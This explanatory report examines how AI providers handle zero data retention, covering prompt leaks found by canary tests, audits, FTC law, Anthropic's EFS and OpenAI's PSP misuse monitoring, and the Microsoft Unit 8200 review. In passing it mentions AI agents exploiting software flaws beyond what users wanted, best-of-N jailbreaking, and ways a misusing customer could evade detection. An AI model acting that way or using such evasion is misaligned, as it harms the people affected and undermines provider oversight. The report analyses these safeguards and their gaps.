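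These results are weaker evidence about large labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three breached companies were hosting companies, and Dragos considers dealing directly with the model's provider the option with the least exposure. However, its tests did record large US providers fetching links after a request. Some system must have kept those links for a while, possibly for a harmless security scan, but this conflicts with ZDR only if the requests carried the flag.

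A clean result wouldn't have cleared the large labs either, because a canary detects only people or programs that use the bait. It would miss a company that quietly stored a prompt, or an employee who read one and did nothing with it. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the three breaches and two million prompts, because many of the prompts went to the same companies.

### Routers, resellers and backup routes

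Some of the leaks happened at companies that customers may not have known they were using. A router such as OpenRouter gives customers a single API and passes their requests to a pool of hosting companies. If one host is busy or down, the router can automatically switch to another. The first host's promise then protects the customer only if the backup has made the same promise. A host may also forward the request to another company, and every company in the chain can see the whole prompt and answer. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, writes that privacy flags bind only the first company in the chain. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping secrets out of prompts, but Dragos's evidence supports the point. Prompts sent to US hosts that resell the Chinese lab's models triggered the same link-fetching.

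Open marketplaces, which send each request to the seller with the lowest price, were worse. Dragos found sellers who had turned on logging and were collecting whatever came through. One of them, apparently at home in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos's test server. Dragos also found a router forwarding some traffic to such a marketplace without disclosing it. The router's operator said this had stopped.

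Three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter removed three providers and notified all customers who might have been affected, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint here is one company's version of one model). Some belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven failures. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It didn't name the three providers it removed, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached.

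OpenRouter is now building its own version of the canary tests and checking network paths for hidden forwarding. An endpoint that lost ZDR status has to pass validation to get it back. These steps are sensible, but they suggest that the ZDR label previously depended largely on the hosting companies' own claims.

Customers can reduce the risk by restricting each OpenRouter request to ZDR endpoints. Turning off training in the account settings doesn't exclude companies that store prompts.

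### Checking that nothing was kept

A customer gets the same answer whether the provider discards the prompt or keeps it. A canary can sometimes reveal a retained copy, but no outside test can prove that the provider kept nothing. An engineer who switched off ordinary request logging could easily have missed MiniMax's links, which were in security logs, and Together AI's samples, which were in a test dataset.

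Most business customers therefore rely on auditors. In the United States the usual document is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the criteria for confidentiality, which include disposing of data, are optional. Auditors look at samples and settings but don't search every server for stray copies, and they may leave out subcontractors. A customer that wants assurance about ZDR has to check that the auditor tested that setting on the service the customer uses.

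EU and UK data protection law goes further by requiring contracts to give customers the right to audit companies that process personal data for them, including through inspections. In practice, large providers usually steer customers toward existing audit reports.

Some providers offer technical evidence instead. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains the method. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operator should not be able to look into. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the code running there. Before sending anything, the customer's software can compare the certificate with the published code, then encrypt the prompt so that only that code can read it. If the code saves nothing, the customer has much better evidence for ZDR than a contract provides.

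Two companies that sell this protection disclosed breaches in November 2026. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the protected code included an administrative function that could run new code without a password, and a second bug let outsiders reach it. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that on November 8 the intruder could have watched requests during processing, including those in its confidential mode.

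Volunteer reviewers had noticed NEAR AI's missing password in August but overlooked the other steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a separate weakness at the reseller Venice that would let an insider read encrypted answers. A certificate identifies the code, but someone still has to check it for flaws. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025.

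### False promises and the FTC

If a provider breaks a ZDR promise, the customer can sue for breach of contract, but the customer first has to find out and usually has to prove a loss to recover much. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need to prove a loss. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies selling access to AI models that they could violate the law by breaking privacy promises to their customers.

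The FTC looks at the overall impression a claim makes, so a prominent promise of "zero" may be deceptive even if the documentation discloses an exception deep in its text. The case for deception would be weaker if the customer were a large business whose lawyers had negotiated the exceptions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. A router that labels endpoints ZDR solely because their operators say so could have trouble meeting that standard, though this is an inference from cases about other products.

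The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum involved a similar promise. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and told users it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that until at least October 2019 the company had deleted none of them. It also alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition. In the settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos and videos. It also agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' images, and losing a model could cost an AI company far more than a fine.

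Everalbum paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first violation of Section 5. A company that later breaks a settlement order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC can also demand internal documents and sworn testimony, which lets it look for copies that a customer couldn't find. It has less power over foreign companies. US law lets it pursue conduct abroad that foreseeably injures people in the United States, but it would struggle to collect evidence from a lab in Beijing or enforce an order against a marketplace seller working from home in France.

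## How did providers come to monitor records held by their customers?

In June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable models without a ZDR option. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering a compromise. Records of what a customer sends and receives go into storage that the customer controls, where automated safety systems search them for misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing (PSP).

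### Thirty days for covered models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the first "covered models," its term for models so capable that it wants extra safeguards on them. Both use the same underlying model. Only approved partners can use Mythos, while Fable is generally available and has added protections, especially in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their content. The rule affected customers with ZDR, who now had to accept storage or stay with older models. Anthropic's main reason was that it needed to detect misuse that spans multiple requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a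 prompt and hopes that one gets through.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags one, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. If the customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the records stay with that cloud company.

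Customers could limit the rule to part of their work. The medical software firm could turn on storage in one workspace (a section of its account) and use Fable there, and send its doctors' notes to an older Claude model in another workspace that kept ZDR. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* rules out ZDR by default in any workspace with access to the models it covers. So the firm would have had to keep its most sensitive work away from the best model, and that may have been the work it most wanted help with.

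### Refusals and a rival's offer

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no figure. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that customers generally understood the reasons for the rule, but many found it hard to live with, especially in regulated industries. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all of its own customers and amend their contracts. Rules also limit who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not have the right clearance, however careful the company was.

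Anthropic had predicted in its August 14 Risk Report that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also expected real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Five days later, in its August 19 preview of PSP, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. It didn't name Anthropic, but it complained that makers of recent models required customers to let them keep sensitive content. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal interpreted this as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers.

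Anthropic announced EFS on September 1, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. The company had obvious commercial reasons to compromise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and that it was preparing to go public.

But EFS can't have been only a reply to OpenAI. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months on it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Scott DePasquale, who runs the center, said they had worked out who would hold the data and the keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

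### Did Anthropic drop its rule?

Some readers concluded that Anthropic had given up on retention. Willing (2026) was more careful in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* than the headline suggests, writing that EFS would "eventually" give customers the privacy of ZDR.

The thirty-day requirement remains the default for every covered model, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added to the list on November 9. In September, Anthropic added a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with ZDR for their own internal business applications until they can move to EFS. Some products built on Claude may offer the same option to their own eligible business customers. The exception doesn't mention the Mythos models, so the headline was wrong about those too. Anthropic can modify or withdraw the exception, including in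 response to misuse.

This exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument, made when it announced EFS, that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was not sufficient for these models. The company agreed to do roughly that for eligible customers for several months. It may have judged that established companies using Fable internally pose little risk. The limit to internal applications is consistent with that judgment, since it excludes most anonymous end users. Anthropic may instead, or also, have decided that it had to keep these customers while it built EFS.

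### How PSP works

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's setup guide by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of the PSP rollout to September 22. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in the same month, and its documentation now refers customers to one.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what PSP is for. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in another conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest that the person is preparing an attack.

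Under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI's real-time classifiers still score each exchange. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record, but no copy. Customers can add their own encryption key, in which case OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the record.

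Automated systems then examine related records together. If they find a worrying pattern, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and may send some of them to OpenAI to appeal a decision or help with an investigation. OpenAI's exception for images that may be CSAM still applies.

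The selection step could be a weak point, because PSP can only connect exchanges that it has some record of. If no classifier referred either question in Houze's example, PSP would store both only by luck. If it sampled 10% of exchanges at random, it would have a 1% chance of storing both. For an attack made up of ten innocent-looking requests, the chance of storing at least two would be about 26%. Convective doesn't give the actual sampling rate, which may be higher or lower. Classifiers can also refer requests that are far too innocent to block, which would raise these chances a lot.

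### Private Retention and Safety Retention

OpenAI has two other arrangements for customers who normally have ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. It can impose either on a particular customer for particular models, after notifying the customer in writing.

The milder one is Private Retention with PSP, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off. OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. On at least two of OpenAI's text interfaces, these logs may include flagged content and a sample of other requests. So a customer under Private Retention no longer has zero retention in the ordinary sense, although it keeps most of the protection from human review.

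In August OpenAI said that customers would control the encryption keys for content on its infrastructure, and that its staff would have no copy of the keys. This is a little hard to reconcile with the exception for legally required review, because staff couldn't read the content unless the customer cooperated. The exception may cover only the CSAM images that OpenAI already keeps, but customers with strict confidentiality duties should ask OpenAI what it covers.

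OpenAI may impose Safety Retention on a customer where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI can then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its policies, and its staff can read that content. The customer's other content is unaffected. Safety Retention is the only one of OpenAI's PSP-era arrangements that routinely lets its staff find out what a flagged customer typed.

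### How EFS works

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that EFS had entered public beta. If the medical software firm joins, its prompts and answers go into its own account at Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, under its own encryption keys and access rules. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the transfer is complete.

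Automated systems then scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the firm's credentials. They also look for AI agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

If a thief is using the firm's key to attack other companies, the system should create a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The firm's security team can pick it up from its cloud storage or have it sent to the software it already uses for other security alerts. The team then reads the stored conversations to check whether the alert is right, and can cancel the key.

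Anthropic doesn't specify what it learns from the flags. Its announcement says they go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there", and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. The company can presumably still suspend an account based on its real-time classifiers. It says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic from customers with temporary ZDR. But EFS is meant to detect patterns across requests, and its alerts about them may never reach anyone at Anthropic.

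It is also unclear how long customers would have to keep the records. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers would store them under their own retention policies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would remain and only the storage location would change. If a customer could delete everything after a few days, the software would miss campaigns that unfold slowly.

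A customer can also use EFS without all of its privacy features. In September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options that the customer has to turn on. EFS itself is free, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and for each time the software reads or writes the data.

### Who runs the scanner

On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the EFS safeguards, and the data never leaves that company's environment. If a bank already keeps its files with Amazon, no new company handles its data. Microsoft's version was not ready when the beta began.

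Under this arrangement, Amazon too may know something Anthropic doesn't. If Amazon's systems detect a pattern in a Bedrock customer's traffic, Amazon might act on it or tell Anthropic, but the published descriptions don't say that it will do either.

Keeping records in customers' storage could also make coordinated accounts harder to spot. Both companies say they want to catch people who spread their activity across accounts, as the operators of the Alibaba-linked distillation campaign did. When the records sit in thousands of separate storage accounts under different keys, the scanner has to compare data from unrelated customers, or at least summaries of it. Neither announcement explains whether the scanner does this. Someone who used Claude through both Amazon and Google would leave part of the evidence with each.

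The table compares these systems with ordinary retention and plain ZDR. The EFS row assumes that the customer has turned on all three options.

| Arrangement | Where content sits afterward | Who investigates an alert | What the provider's staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention, including the 30-day rule | With the provider or cloud company | Provider | Metadata, classifier scores and, after a flag, the content |
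| Plain ZDR | Nowhere, apart from the exceptions | Provider, usually without the text | Metadata and classifier results, but no patterns that only the text would show |
| OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage (referred and sampled exchanges only) | Customer | Category and severity of the alert |
| OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's storage, encrypted | Customer | Category and severity; content only if the law requires human review |
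| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage (flagged content only) | OpenAI | The flagged content |
| Anthropic: EFS | Customer's storage | Customer | Real-time classifier results; Anthropic has not said whether it sees Safety Cases |

### Two arguments that ended up close together

Anthropic based its case on the danger of the models. In explaining the June rule, it cited state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. When it announced EFS in September, it also cited agents that turn destructive without being told to and thieves who use a customer's credentials. It stressed that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, so retention was not a way to get more training material.

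OpenAI started with its customers, who hold health records, financial data and other people's secrets, and many of whom have promised not to let outsiders keep them. It accepted that a safety system needs some context over time (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026), but argued that the provider's staff don't need to see it. It added that context can also clear people of suspicion by helping distinguish legitimate work from misuse.

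In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the disagreement as one about evidence, in which Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the evidence and the provider to hold only the alert. This description was good on August 24 but out of date eight days later, because with EFS Anthropic also leaves the evidence with the customer. Anthropic may hold even less of the alert than OpenAI does.

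### Is it still access if only software reads it?

The strongest complaint about both systems is that even if a provider's employees can't see the records, its systems may still be able to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this point and notes that software the provider wrote has to decrypt the records to scan them, wherever they are stored.

Even when customers hold the encryption keys, the provider's software can read whatever they have given it permission to decrypt. OpenAI explains how customer-held keys work in its general key management service, which may differ from PSP. The customer creates a key in its own cloud account, where the key stays, and gives OpenAI a role with permission to encrypt and decrypt. If the customer withdraws that permission, the scanner should stop working.

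A provider could change the software to read more, and so could an intruder or a government with the power to compel the provider. The thieves in the largest breach that Dragos uncovered probably copied traffic as it arrived, and someone who took control of a scanner might be able to copy stored records in the same way.

Under the new systems, a customer that chose ZDR so that no extra copy would exist loses part of what it wanted. Anyone who sends a doctor's note to OpenAI or Anthropic has to trust their systems with the text, since the software must read the prompt for the model to answer it. With plain ZDR, that trust is needed only while the request is being processed, but the new systems extend it for weeks. If EFS stores everything for 30 days, the medical software firm will hold a second set of 300,000 notes that a thief could steal or a court could demand. PSP should store fewer,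 since it keeps only referred and sampled exchanges.

The better reply is that engineers can restrict what the software does. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that encryption, protected hardware and signed proof of which code is running can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. An outsider could then check that the scanner can send out only a category and a severity. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates seem especially hard, because the customer learns little about this month's scanner from an inspection of last month's.

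Gogia's more basic answer is that people who want a system to detect behavior over time have to accept some memory somewhere. That memory can sometimes be as small as the two running totals in the made-up example of ten flags. Neither company has publicly explained why it needs the full text for the kinds of misuse where totals might be enough.

### What outsiders haven't tested

By early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed the exact criteria its software uses to classify something as unsafe. Pogorelec's account of the November beta mentions no audit.

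An audit can find serious problems in systems like these. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta uses to run AI features on users' messages in protected hardware. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a server with compromised old firmware could falsely report which security updates it had. A user's app would then have trusted a machine from which an attacker could steal data. Meta fixed this by having the app check the update level against data signed by the chipmaker AMD, which the firmware can't forge. The flaw was in the hardware checks themselves, and customers could not have found it by reading a product announcement.

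An audit of that kind would show whether PSP and EFS leak, but not how much misuse they catch or how many innocent users they flag. Customers could find out some of this themselves. A bank could agree with the provider to stage a harmless imitation of an attack across twenty sessions, using several employees' accounts, and see whether an alert arrives. Repeating this with different attacks would give a rough detection rate. The banks that helped design EFS employ people to run such exercises, and it would be useful if the banks published the results.

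### When the customer is the misuser

Both systems depend on the customer wanting to stop misuse. That is reasonable for a large bank with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, and the bank's own team will probably investigate better than the provider could. It works badly if the customer's leaders are misusing the model.

Under EFS, such a customer would receive the alerts about itself and could ignore them or use them to learn which of its methods the software detects. The platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude used a ZDR service to hide their content. With EFS, the company behind that service would have received the warnings and might have acted on them. But if the platform's developers had been the EFS customer, they would have learned that their scheme was attracting attention. Anthropic decides who is eligible, which gives it some protection, depending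 on how well it checks them.

PSP gives OpenAI more information. The customer cannot stop a run of severe cybersecurity alerts on its account from reaching OpenAI, and OpenAI can suspend the account without reading any records. The customer may answer that it was testing its own defenses. OpenAI can ask for the records, but the customer chooses which ones to send. A customer misusing the service could also delete records early, although OpenAI's index should show that they are missing, which OpenAI could treat as a warning sign.

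OpenAI could then impose Safety Retention and read whatever its classifiers flag from that point on, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. A criminal who receives the notice can stop, or move to another provider, before OpenAI has stored any prompts. Safety Retention therefore probably works best when the customer is honest and wants help with one of its users.

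## Can a provider act on misuse without reading content?

A provider can suspend a customer without reading content because it needs only a contract and a good reason for suspicion, not proof. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit and said it had not opened any of the customer's files. But it acted only after journalists told it what to look for, about three years after the alleged misuse began.

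### What a ZDR provider still has

OpenAI collects account, usage and billing records, support requests, profiles of people who log in directly, and the templates customers use to set the format of answers. An investigator could learn a lot from a template with blanks for a victim's name, a ransom and a deadline, though few criminals would use such explicit labels.

Usage records can show that a customer's usage changed without showing why. Fortune reports that the Associated Press found the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. A provider could see such a jump in its billing records without knowing whether the military was translating intercepted calls, searching for hostages or doing paperwork.

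Customers are another source of information about misuse. OpenAI's services agreement requires them to report unauthorized access promptly, and those with PSP or EFS can also pass on the alerts they receive. These reports help against thieves but are much less useful when the customer is the suspect.

Providers can also act on tips from victims, journalists and governments, but zero data retention (ZDR) makes these tips harder to use. Someone who receives a phishing email can forward it to the provider, but the email doesn't show which account produced it. A provider with 30 days of logs can search them for the wording. Under ZDR, the tip has to include something that matches the records the provider still keeps, such as an account name, an API key or a payment card. Police who have seized a criminal's computer may have these details, but most victims won't.

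### The allegations about Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, along with leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, were on servers in the Netherlands by July, but the reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

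Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance. According to one intelligence source, executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to know exactly what the files were, but could easily guess. The unit had told them that it was out of server space and that the files were audio.

The Israeli military also said after publication that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft said it had found evidence that Israel's defense ministry was using Azure storage. The two statements may be compatible if "working with" means something narrow, but a provider that relied on the denial would have stopped investigating.

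### What Microsoft checked and what it stopped

Microsoft (2025) had already published the result of a first review in May. After interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The Guardian's article led to a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

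Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the interim result on September 25. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used only Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He gave two principles for the review: Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it doesn't access customers' content in this type of investigation. He defended the second as a matter of privacy and customers' trust in Microsoft's services. Smith cited no technical barrier to reading the files, so leaving them unread appears to have been a choice. A ZDR provider wouldn't have had that choice for past requests.

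The records showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft then disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. This is a sensible precaution when nobody has read the files, because the customer may be the only one able to show that it did nothing wrong.

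The decision may not have stopped the surveillance. An Israeli security official said it would not damage the military's operational capabilities, according to an AP report published by SecurityWeek as *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Microsoft wouldn't tell the AP how it would prevent the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to excerpts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli news reports that the unit had backed up the data before losing access.

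### Why the second review found more

Neither review appears to have involved reading the ministry's content, so the results probably differed because the second review had a more specific question. The first covered the broad question of whether the military had used Microsoft's products to harm people, while the second could focus on finding one unit's audio files in one country. A large storage bill in the Netherlands is weak evidence by itself, since the files could be satellite images or backups, but it is much stronger evidence when several sources say that the unit keeps intercepted calls there. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

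Some of the missing information may already have been inside Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) relays a report by the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in 2026. Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and opened an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. With these steps, Microsoft could catch a similar case earlier without reading a customer's files.

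The Decoder also points out that the investigation never established what the unit had stored or how the unit had used it. Microsoft's evidence was enough to end some subscriptions, but it would be a weak basis for publicly alleging a particular crime.

The method also works better for some kinds of misuse than others. A customer can't easily hide thousands of terabytes of data from the provider that bills for it. But a ZDR customer who plans a cyberattack in twenty requests leaves usage records much like any other customer's, and a journalist is unlikely to hear about it. The case is therefore good evidence that a provider can act against a large, long-running program, but it provides little evidence about small or brief misuse.

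### Making the customer responsible

OpenAI's rule that ZDR customers are responsible for their users' conduct adds little by itself, because its services agreement already makes every customer responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by end users of the customer's app. The larger practical change is that OpenAI no longer has its own copy of the content, so it is less likely to notice when a customer neglects its moderation or reporting duties.

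Many customers are well placed to do this work. The medical software firm knows its doctors by name and knows what an ordinary note looks like, so a question about nerve agents would stand out. The firm can also send text through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier for harmful content. OpenAI keeps no abuse monitoring logs for that endpoint and allows its use under ZDR, so the check leaves no extra copy with OpenAI.

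But a small firm may have nobody to investigate the results, and a general filter won't notice a doctor who is inflating insurance claims. The firm also can't see that one of its users is doing the same thing through ten other companies' apps. Some customers have also promised their own clients that they won't keep any text, so the contract leaves monitoring to a company that has no more access to past text than OpenAI does. Since OpenAI approves ZDR customers individually, it could ask each one how it will monitor its users before approving it.

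### When the customer is a reseller

A reseller may be contractually responsible for people it has never dealt with. Under the April 2025 enterprise terms of xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, the customer is responsible for each of its end users, who have no direct contract with xAI. If those end users are allowed to build xAI's service into their own products, the customer is also responsible for the users of those products.

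This makes formal responsibility clear, but it doesn't give the reseller any information. Suppose the medical software firm buys its access through a reseller. The provider knows the reseller, the reseller knows the firm, and only the firm knows the doctor. A complaint about the doctor has to pass through the provider and the reseller before it reaches someone who can identify the doctor. If the firm keeps no logs either, it may not be able to tell which doctor sent the request.

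Anthropic has avoided this problem for some cybersecurity work by dealing directly with the reseller's customers. Cursor sells a programming tool that offers several companies' models. A Cursor customer that wants Claude with looser cybersecurity safeguards has to apply to Anthropic, and any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* states that Cursor doesn't set the terms or take on any of the obligations. In August 2026, ZDR was off for requests to those models. Anthropic therefore knew who the customer was and could keep the content, but doing this for every business that buys AI through a reseller would be a lot of work.

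### Checking customers before they start

Providers vet customers most carefully when they offer models that refuse less. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model for security professionals, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company warned that access to such models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially through third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

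By late November, approval for Daybreak, OpenAI's program for such customers, did not automatically include ZDR. GPT-6 Cyber requires its own approval, and a project with ZDR can use it only if PSP is set up. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for outsiders.

At first, organizations with ZDR weren't eligible for Anthropic's looser cybersecurity safeguards, according to its April 2026 *Cyber Use Case* form. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now requires data retention by default, but organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use ZDR on all the program's models for internal work. A company needs separate approval for each service it offers to outside customers. If customers use the service themselves, data retention has to be on, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve services that let customers prompt the model.

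The program has three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Individuals and organizations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks to test a system's defenses | Organizations with evidence of their expertise | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, after a review in collaboration with the US government | Up to 25 |

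Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for the top two tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks, control the devices their staff use, and replace API keys at least every seven days. Replacing keys that often would have helped against the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used one stolen key for about three weeks. From December 15, Anthropic won't allow long-lived keys even in the Defense tier.

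Vetting also makes classifier scores more useful, without the provider having to read any prompts. In the earlier made-up example, there were ten legitimate researchers for every misuser, and each triggered as many flags as a misuser did, so only about 9% of heavily flagged accounts belonged to misusers. Suppose nine of every ten researchers verify themselves and the misusers can't. Misusers would then hold about half of the heavily flagged accounts that remain unverified.

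But vetting can't detect that an approved company has since hired a dishonest employee, or that a thief has taken over one of its computers. Both providers generally require some storage or scanning as well, so they evidently don't think vetting is enough. Anthropic makes an exception for customers' internal use, where it relies on vetting, real-time classifiers and the contract.

### Classified and isolated systems

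When a government runs software on its own machines, the provider can lose the usage records too. Microsoft wrote in May 2025 that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. It also couldn't see the Israeli ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied, and its review covered neither. An AI model on an isolated classified network would raise the same problem, though Microsoft wasn't describing those systems in particular. The provider might not even learn how many requests the government sent. Employees with security clearances may see more, but secrecy rules can stop them from telling their managers. Microsoft is now reviewing how it oversees clearances in some countries outside the United States. Without usage records, a provider has to rely mainly on what it can find out before signing a contract and on tips from people who may be breaking the law by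 talking. Enforcement elsewhere could also make such deployments more common, since Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies if those companies cut them off too readily.

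## What does the law mean by willful blindness?

English courts began developing the rule that willful blindness can count as knowledge in about 1860. A classic example is an innkeeper who believes that guests are gambling in his back room and arranges never to go in. The rule was meant to stop people like him from escaping punishment by truthfully saying they hadn't seen anything. American courts adopted it, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court settled on a definition under which failing to look isn't enough by itself.

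### The car from Tijuana

In the leading American case, Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. He and a friend testified that a stranger had approached them in a Tijuana bar, offered to sell them marijuana, and then offered $100 for driving a car across the border. The friend declined, but Jewell accepted. According to a federal agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had checked the glove box, the trunk and under the front seat, found nothing, and assumed that the border officers wouldn't find anything either. He had noticed an odd empty space in the trunk but hadn't investigated it.

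The law punished only people who carried drugs "knowingly." The trial judge told the jury it could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as the only reason for his ignorance was a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The jury convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict by a vote of nine to four.

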